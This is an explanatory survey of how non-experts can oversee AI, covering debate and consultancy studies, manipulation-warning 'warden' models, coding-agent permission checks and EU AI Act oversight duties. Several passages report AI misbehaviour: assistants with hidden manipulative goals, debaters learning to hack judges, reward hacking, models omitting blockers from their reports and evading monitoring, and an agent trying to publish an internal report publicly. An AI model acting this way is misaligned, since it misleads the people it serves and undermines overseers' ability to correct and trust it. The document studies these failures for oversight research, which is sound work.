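In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, results were better than the AI fact-checker's alone when people judged only the sentences on which it had low confidence. This worked for a range of confidence cut-offs below 0.74, partly because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences. It would help little if people and the AI did poorly on the same sentences.

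The researchers also tried nine versions of an assistant on the 280 most doubtful sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The versions differed in how much of the AI's work they showed. The table compares the results for seven of them with the results for people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
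| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) | No clear effect (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | Slightly less accurate, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
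| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence. These combinations helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no significant improvement overall. Quotations from web pages were the only help that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

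The two opposing analyses amounted to a one-round debate. They stopped people from relying too much on the AI, but didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the analyses.

With practice, people without help improved from judging 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, the fullest version of the assistant made people significantly less accurate on the doubtful sentences. An owner who wants to know how long her site should hold a slot during payment would therefore do better to ask for the payment company's guidance, with links, than for a confident recommendation.

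### Two models in debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the answer whose defender responded better to the other's points. She doesn't have to think of objections herself, because each side has a reason to supply them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method for AI safety in 2018. It depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

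Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so consultancy is the easy comparison that Recchia's team warned about.

Earlier experiments with human judges differed in what the debaters had that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, who could read and quote from a story that the judge hadn't seen. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave AI debaters a story hidden from the judge and a tool that marked genuine quotations. Human judges scored 88%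 with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gave the debaters reference sources on COVID-19.

Private documents make the judge's task easier because she can see that a quotation is genuine and that it contradicts one side, even if she knows nothing about the story. A debate about whether a program is secure gives her fewer things she can check this way.

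Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people already had strong opinions about it. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

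Consultants persuaded many people in both directions, which the average for consultancy doesn't show. About 75% of people who started with the wrong answer ended up right when the consultant argued for the right one, but only 49% of those who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. People evidently found it hard to tell a good adviser from a bad one when they heard only one.

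### Ten topics and 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, accepted at NeurIPS 2026), the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no private documents, and their only advantage over the judges was that they knew more. The results cover 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft.

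For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten matching pairs of specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether anyone has built an aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound. One specific pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks no such aircraft ever flew will prefer the false one.

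Participants first chose between the general statements. They then chose between the specific ones and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate with three short arguments from each side, they chose between the specific statements again.

The researchers used the answers to the general question to balance the sample. They called people who picked the true general statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and randomly removed responses from whichever group was too large. The main debate experiment ended up with 47 grounded and 45 erroneous participants. If most participants had been well informed, a high score after the debate might only have reflected what they already knew. Balancing the groups let the researchers see how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

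Before the debate, 41.3% of these 92 people chose the right specific statement. Afterwards 57.6% did, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong.

Consultancy didn't help. Among the 80 people who questioned a single copy of Claude, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

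In a third experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the main debate experiment. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the score was not significantly better than guessing.

### Why 57.6% is a weak result

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. With only 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is roughly ten points either way, so the result is not clearly better than chance. The improvement looks large partly because people started below chance. By design, about half of them held a false general belief, and the false specific statements were written to appeal to people with that belief. Accuracy in that group rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the wrong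 statement after reading the debate. Accuracy in the grounded group rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

The comparison with consultancy is also less decisive than it looks. The consultancy group started ten points higher and included more grounded than erroneous people. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the consultancy group's loss of 2.5 points and the other group's gain of 16.

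The paper doesn't report the deference baseline, which is how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right if someone had simply asked it. But the researchers did ask weaker models the questions before showing them any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% correctly, and even Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored 72.3%. A participant who copied the answers of either model would probably have done much better than the people who read the debates. Debate is meant for situations in which nobody can rely on a model's direct answer, so copying may not always be an option.

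### When the judge is an AI

If AI models could judge debates well, developers could use them to supervise stronger models without involving people. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
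| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The researchers argue that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen the facts in their training data, so most of their answers were already right, and debate could make more of them wrong than it could correct. Gemma presumably had more to learn but was worse at evaluating the arguments.

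To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to start from either the true or the false general statement. Under these instructions, debate significantly improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when Claude Sonnet 4 started from the false statement, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

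Other work has similar findings. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But an earlier Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found that debate can lower the judge's accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, on questions where the debaters had no extra documents.

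### An adviser that watches the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested help that arrives during a conversation, whereas a critic or a debater deals with a finished answer. A second model, the warden, reads a person's conversation with an AI assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sends the person private advice or stays silent. It can't block or change anything, so the person has to decide whether a warning is fair. That should be easier than spotting manipulation unaided, because the warning is about something the assistant has just written.

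In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which files a coding agent could use, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. In those conversations, people made the decision that matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would have made that decision anyway, so not all of the 65.4% was due to persuasion. The warden reduced the rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

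The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment scenario, it sometimes labeled an honest interest in the best expected return as manipulation.

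Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the assistant is trying to manipulate the person. If a manipulated decision and a needlessly cautious one do equal harm, the warden helps when

35.0 × a > 8.6 × (1 − a)

which is true when *a* is more than about 20%. In the study it was 50%. A salon owner who uses a reputable assistant may face manipulation far less often, and then the false alarms would outweigh the protection. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a needlessly cautious one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for a large investment, or for access to her customers' records, than for choosing the site's colours.

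The study didn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having any warning at all. In simulations with AI models playing the people, the content of the advice seemed to matter, but Wachowiak and colleagues also found that a single model predicted real people's decisions poorly.

### Trusting the helper

One objection is that if the owner can't tell whether the first model is right about the payment code, she can't tell whether the critic, the debater or the warden is right either. The consultancy results support this objection, because people became more confident after talking to a single AI adviser, whether or not it had told them the truth.

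She doesn't need to trust a helper as much if she can check what it gives her. If a wrong password opens the staff page, there is a fault, whether or not she trusts the critic that suggested the test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the verifier of an AI's claims, and bases its guarantees on two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a properly done check misses a false claim 20% of the time, and she does one check in ten wrongly. If every wrongly done check also lets the claim through, a single check misses it 28% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. Three independent checks all miss it only about 2% of the time. But if she misunderstands the check, she will probably get it wrong all three times. Nobody has measured these rates for salon owners checking payment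 code.

There are many claims that a layperson can't check. For these, researchers have suggested giving the AI helpers opposing incentives, using models that are independent of each other, and asking several judges.

Debate relies on opposed incentives, since a model that lies risks having its opponent expose the lie. Some evidence supports this. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found a similar contrast in the mistakes of human judges. In debate, 46% of the mistakes happened because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would be less likely to do. In consultancy,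 52% happened because the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better.

An honest opponent doesn't help, however, if the judge can't follow the objection. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 12 logic-puzzle debates that an AI judge decided wrongly and attributes 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on the point. In two other debates, on general-knowledge questions, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

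Debaters can learn during training to exploit such weaknesses, a behaviour researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved their accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Carro and colleagues also report that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training through debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. In that work, the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, because the debater may have made the result up. A lay judge could follow the first instruction but may not know which results are advanced.

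An independent helper model has no stake in the first model's success and doesn't share its blind spots. It needn't be as capable as the model it watches. In simulated conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues found that assistants with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a helper watching, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. The owner could therefore choose a simpler helper that she has better reason to trust.

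Finding a model with different blind spots is harder. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore add less than it seems to, particularly if both models were trained on much the same text.

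Several human judges may do better than one. After running three of their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. With a simple majority vote, the juries' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to the more confident jurors, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any method they tried with people. At the end, two more of the 72 juries were correct with weighted votes than with the simple vote.

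Voting works by cancelling out individual mistakes. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

If each member is right 40% of the time, the same formula gives 35%, so voting makes a misinformed group less accurate than its individual members. In Carro's experiment, juries using weighted voting reached 86.1% accuracy when most members had started with the true general belief, but 44.4% when most had started with the false one.

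When people discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy did not improve; it was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. AI judges from the same model tended to adopt the majority's answer, and those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. In panels that mixed different models and simulated personalities, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

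Reading the same AI's opinion can also make human judges less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. But if the salon owner wants three friends to help her judge a dispute about her site, she should collect their answers separately, preferably before they read the same AI's opinion.

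## Supervising agents and deciding when an expert is needed

The salon owner has three years of appointments in a spreadsheet and wants them on her new site. She gives the job to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, changing files and using other software. By the time she returns from cutting hair, the agent may have taken hundreds of actions, and an early mistake may have affected everything after it.

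An agent can ask its overseer for permission before it acts and report on its progress, and she can interrupt it or undo what it has done. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour and step in promptly when it fails. Stepping in helps only if she knows, sees and controls enough to act while the problem is still small. Agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can soon lead to altered data or deleted files.

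The owner is probably worse placed to supervise the agent than the people in that laboratory, because she can open its log but can't understand most of it. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for oversight with the user. Some ways of supervising still suit her better than others.

| Way of supervising | What she has to do | When she can use it well |
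|---|---|---|
| Approval request | Judge an action before it happens | The request is for a plan, or for an action whose effects she understands, such as texting customers |
| Progress report | Notice what is wrong or missing in the agent's own account | The report has figures she can compare with her records |
| Interruption | Notice trouble in time | The trouble appears in something she can see |
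| Undoing | Notice harm afterwards and reverse it | One button restores everything, and nothing has left the system |

Most of the evidence on these comes from people using coding agents, many of whom can program.

### Approving plans and approving commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

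Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

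An automated check that examines each action before it runs blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The company also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, which affects whether the check helps overall. Still, the gap is very large, and a layperson who can't read the commands is unlikely to do better than these testers.

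Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A non-expert then has to make the decisions just when the work has become difficult. She would be wiser to stop and get help than to start clicking "approve".

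Plans suit her better because they are usually in ordinary language and involve her preferences as well as facts. If the agent proposes to move the appointments and then text every customer to confirm, she can strike out the texts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

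### Knowing when to interrupt

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 research, which found that experienced users let Claude run and step in only when needed. Blockchain News reports from the research that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

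These habits are consistent, because someone who approves every action can correct the agent when it asks, while someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt it. The figures don't show whether the interruptions improved the results. People who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who try the tool and leave, so a beginner shouldn't assume she can safely copy them.

Experience with the tool is also different from knowledge of the task. In the 400,000 sessions, a model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

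| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, with evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came from moving from novice to intermediate. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. So the salon owner's knowledge of her business may help her more than a programming course would, at least with booking rules.

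The rating of expertise may depend on how the session went. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session full of confusion could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work and users, but that doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether the finished work was useful in the real world.

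The owner may find it hard to notice trouble before it spreads. She could have the agent move ten appointments and stop, then take a few minutes to compare those ten with the spreadsheet. A wrong date format would probably show up before it had affected three years of records. This gives her a planned point to intervene, so she doesn't need to watch commands for hours.

### Reports that leave things out

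Suppose the agent can't open the spreadsheet for 2024. It moves the appointments from the other two years and reports, "Your appointments are now on the new site." That sentence could be true, but a developer would still want to know that the 2024 file was left out.

OpenAI found this kind of omission in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

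Such omissions do more harm to people who can't inspect the work. In an invented example, an agent hides an obstacle in 5% of jobs. A developer who examines the work finds 80% of these cases, so he misses them in 1% of jobs. An owner who relies on the agent's report misses all 5%. If the agent starts hiding obstacles in 10% of jobs, the developer's figure rises to 2% and the owner's to 10%, an increase five times as large as his.

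An agent can therefore become both more capable and harder for a non-expert to supervise. A second AI model could read the first one's reasoning for her, but that has limits too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

She can ask for a list of everything the agent couldn't do, skipped or replaced with something else. She should also ask for figures she can check. If her spreadsheets contain 9,400 appointments and the site has 6,300, she doesn't need to read code to see that something is missing. Matching totals wouldn't prove that each appointment has the right stylist, but she could look up a few regulars whose history she knows.

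### Undoing

The owner needs less technical knowledge to undo a change than to approve one, because she can judge the change by its effect. If the calendar looks wrong, she can restore yesterday's version without knowing which command caused the problem. But restoring the whole site also removes any bookings customers have made since then. For a big job, she should have the agent work on a copy and replace the live site only after she has looked at the copy.

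Some agent actions can't be undone. On Anthropic's scale for grading harm in real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's whole source code scores 10. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. If the report had been published, deleting it might not have helped, because someone could already have copied it.

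Before the agent starts, the owner should find out which of its actions she could reverse. She should also test the restore button, since an untested backup may not work. The agent needs her explicit permission to send messages, take payments, publish data or delete the only copy of something, however much else she lets it do.

### A procedure for calling in an expert

It would be natural for her to call a developer whenever she feels unsure. But her feeling of certainty is a poor guide. In the experiments by Bowman's and Recchia's teams, people became more confident after working with an AI, often without good reason. It would be safer to decide in advance what she will refer. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the evidence so far, and is untested:

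1. Before the agent starts, list the actions that she can't undo or that could harm other people.
2. When a decision comes up, ask whether it is about what she wants. If so, she makes it herself.
3. If it is about what is true or will work, look for a check whose result she can recognise, such as comparing totals or trying a wrong password.
4. If there is no such check, estimate what a missed error would cost and compare the value of an expert's review with the fee. Refer the decision if the review is worth more, or if an error could harm people in ways that money wouldn't put right.
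5. Give the expert the original request, the agent's log and access to the work. Ask for an independent judgement before showing the agent's conclusion, because people tend to rely too much on an AI's verdict once they have seen it.
6. Record what the expert finds, so that the next estimate is better.

The fourth step requires some arithmetic. Let p be the share of jobs with a serious error, c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and L the loss from each missed error:

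Expected loss per job = p × (1 − c) × L

Suppose a small business uses an agent to update its payment system. Five per cent of the jobs contain a serious error, the owner catches 40% of these, and each one she misses costs $20,000. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $600 per job. An expert who catches 90% would cut this to 0.05 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $100, so hiring the expert saves money if the fee is less than $500 per job.

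This assumes that finding an error prevents the loss and that false alarms cause no losses. The larger problem is that a non-expert doesn't know most of the inputs.

| Input | Value in the example | Can a non-expert estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs with a serious error | 5% | Not from her own experience, since she knows only about errors that came to light |
| Share of errors she catches | 40% | Not without a test, because she can't count the ones she missed |
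| Share of errors the expert catches | 90% | Hardly, and a qualification or reputation is only a rough guide |
| Loss per missed error | $20,000 | Partly. She knows what refunds and lost customers cost, but may not know the legal cost of a data leak |
| The expert's fee | $300 or $800 | Yes, by asking for a quote |

An expert can help her estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of past jobs, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Even if the expert found no errors in 20 jobs, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, which would make a review worth about $1,400. Someone could measure the share of errors she catches by planting ten in work that she then reviews. If she found four, her true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the value of a review could be anywhere from roughly $160 to $780.

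She can still use the formula to see which decisions are clear. No plausible error rate justifies a $300 fee if a missed error would cost $200, but if it would cost $500,000, the review is worth the fee even when only one job in 500 has a serious error. This assumes that the expert reviews the work properly. The paid testers who clicked through permission requests caught far fewer dangerous commands than the 90% assumed here, so asking a developer to approve commands one at a time could waste the fee.

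### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires a competent overseer for some uses of AI. Three of its articles deal with this. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened one and postponed the other two.

| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff | Since 2 February 2025, with the new wording since 27 July 2026 |
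| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design them so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, and stay alert to over-reliance | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

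The December 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. The August 2028 date applies to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 for the systems they use. The European Union can also limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

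Article 4 previously required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. It now states that they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The regulation's preamble explains that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

If the salon were in the EU, Article 4 would apply when the owner's staff used AI at work. A simple booking site wouldn't normally be high-risk. But if she used AI to rank applicants for a stylist's job, she would need a competent overseer from December 2027, who might have to be someone other than her.

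It is harder to say how anyone would check that competence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority and a certificate can show who took a course, but neither shows that the person catches errors. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains no test or pass mark. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand.

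An inspector could, at least in principle, measure an overseer's competence by planting errors in a sample of cases and counting how many the overseer catches and how many correct results she rejects. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the system logs they control for at least six months, which could help an inspector trace past decisions. The Commission could recommend such a test in the guidelines it has to write on applying both articles.

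### Losing a skill or never learning it

People who can oversee AI competently may lose that ability. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that people maintain the skill to oversee a task by doing it, and that AI now does it for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. The piece cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they could have checked. Those studies show people trusting a machine too much, which can happen without any loss of skill.

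Bodkin and colleagues cite two studies of how AI use affects the people who rely on it. In randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI impaired their understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging, and did not save them significant time on average. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of their essays.

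The programming experiments concern people failing to learn something new, and don't show that experienced developers lose old skills over several years. For non-experts, learning is the more relevant question. The salon owner never knew how to debug a website, and these results suggest that having an agent build one won't teach her much about debugging. There is some evidence that people learn by judging without help, since the unaided raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study became more accurate with practice.

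If experts lose skill, non-experts will suffer too, since they refer work to experts that they can't check themselves. In the payment example, an expert whose catch rate fell from 90% to 70% would provide a review worth $300 instead of $500, and the owner would have no way of noticing. The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, which seems sensible for developers. The owner practises her own subject every day she works at the salon, so she is less likely to lose the knowledge she uses to judge the booking rules.

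### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", a direct test of understanding for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of this work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

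In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it, then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people have to answer without AI. They must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and the process that produced it, and be quite familiar with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

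If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem, though they can appeal. Repeated failures lead to heavier consequences, including a ban on the unit's releases and the withdrawal of earlier ones. Auditing only a sample keeps the cost down while giving everyone a reason to prepare. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

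An audit of this kind tests whether people understand the work, but a team can understand a design thoroughly and still miss a fault in it. The auditors also have to be experts. The salon owner would fail an audit of her site's code and couldn't grade her developer's answers, though she could pay a second developer to grade them.

The proposal lets different people understand different parts of the work, as long as someone responsible for each key aspect understands it. On the booking site, the owner could be responsible for the appointment rules, a developer for the code and an accountant for the deposits. This is the closest the proposal comes to a method for combining the judgments of specialists who can each assess only a part.

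Specialists who each check their own part can still miss faults that arise where the parts meet. Suppose each specialist catches 90% of the faults in their own part, but 20% of all faults arise where the parts meet and nobody checks those. Together the specialists catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all faults. For example, the site might charge two deposits to a customer who books a colour and a cut. The owner knows that this is one visit, the developer knows that the site stores it as two appointments, and the accountant knows that each appointment triggers a deposit. To discover the double charge, they would have to follow a single booking through together.
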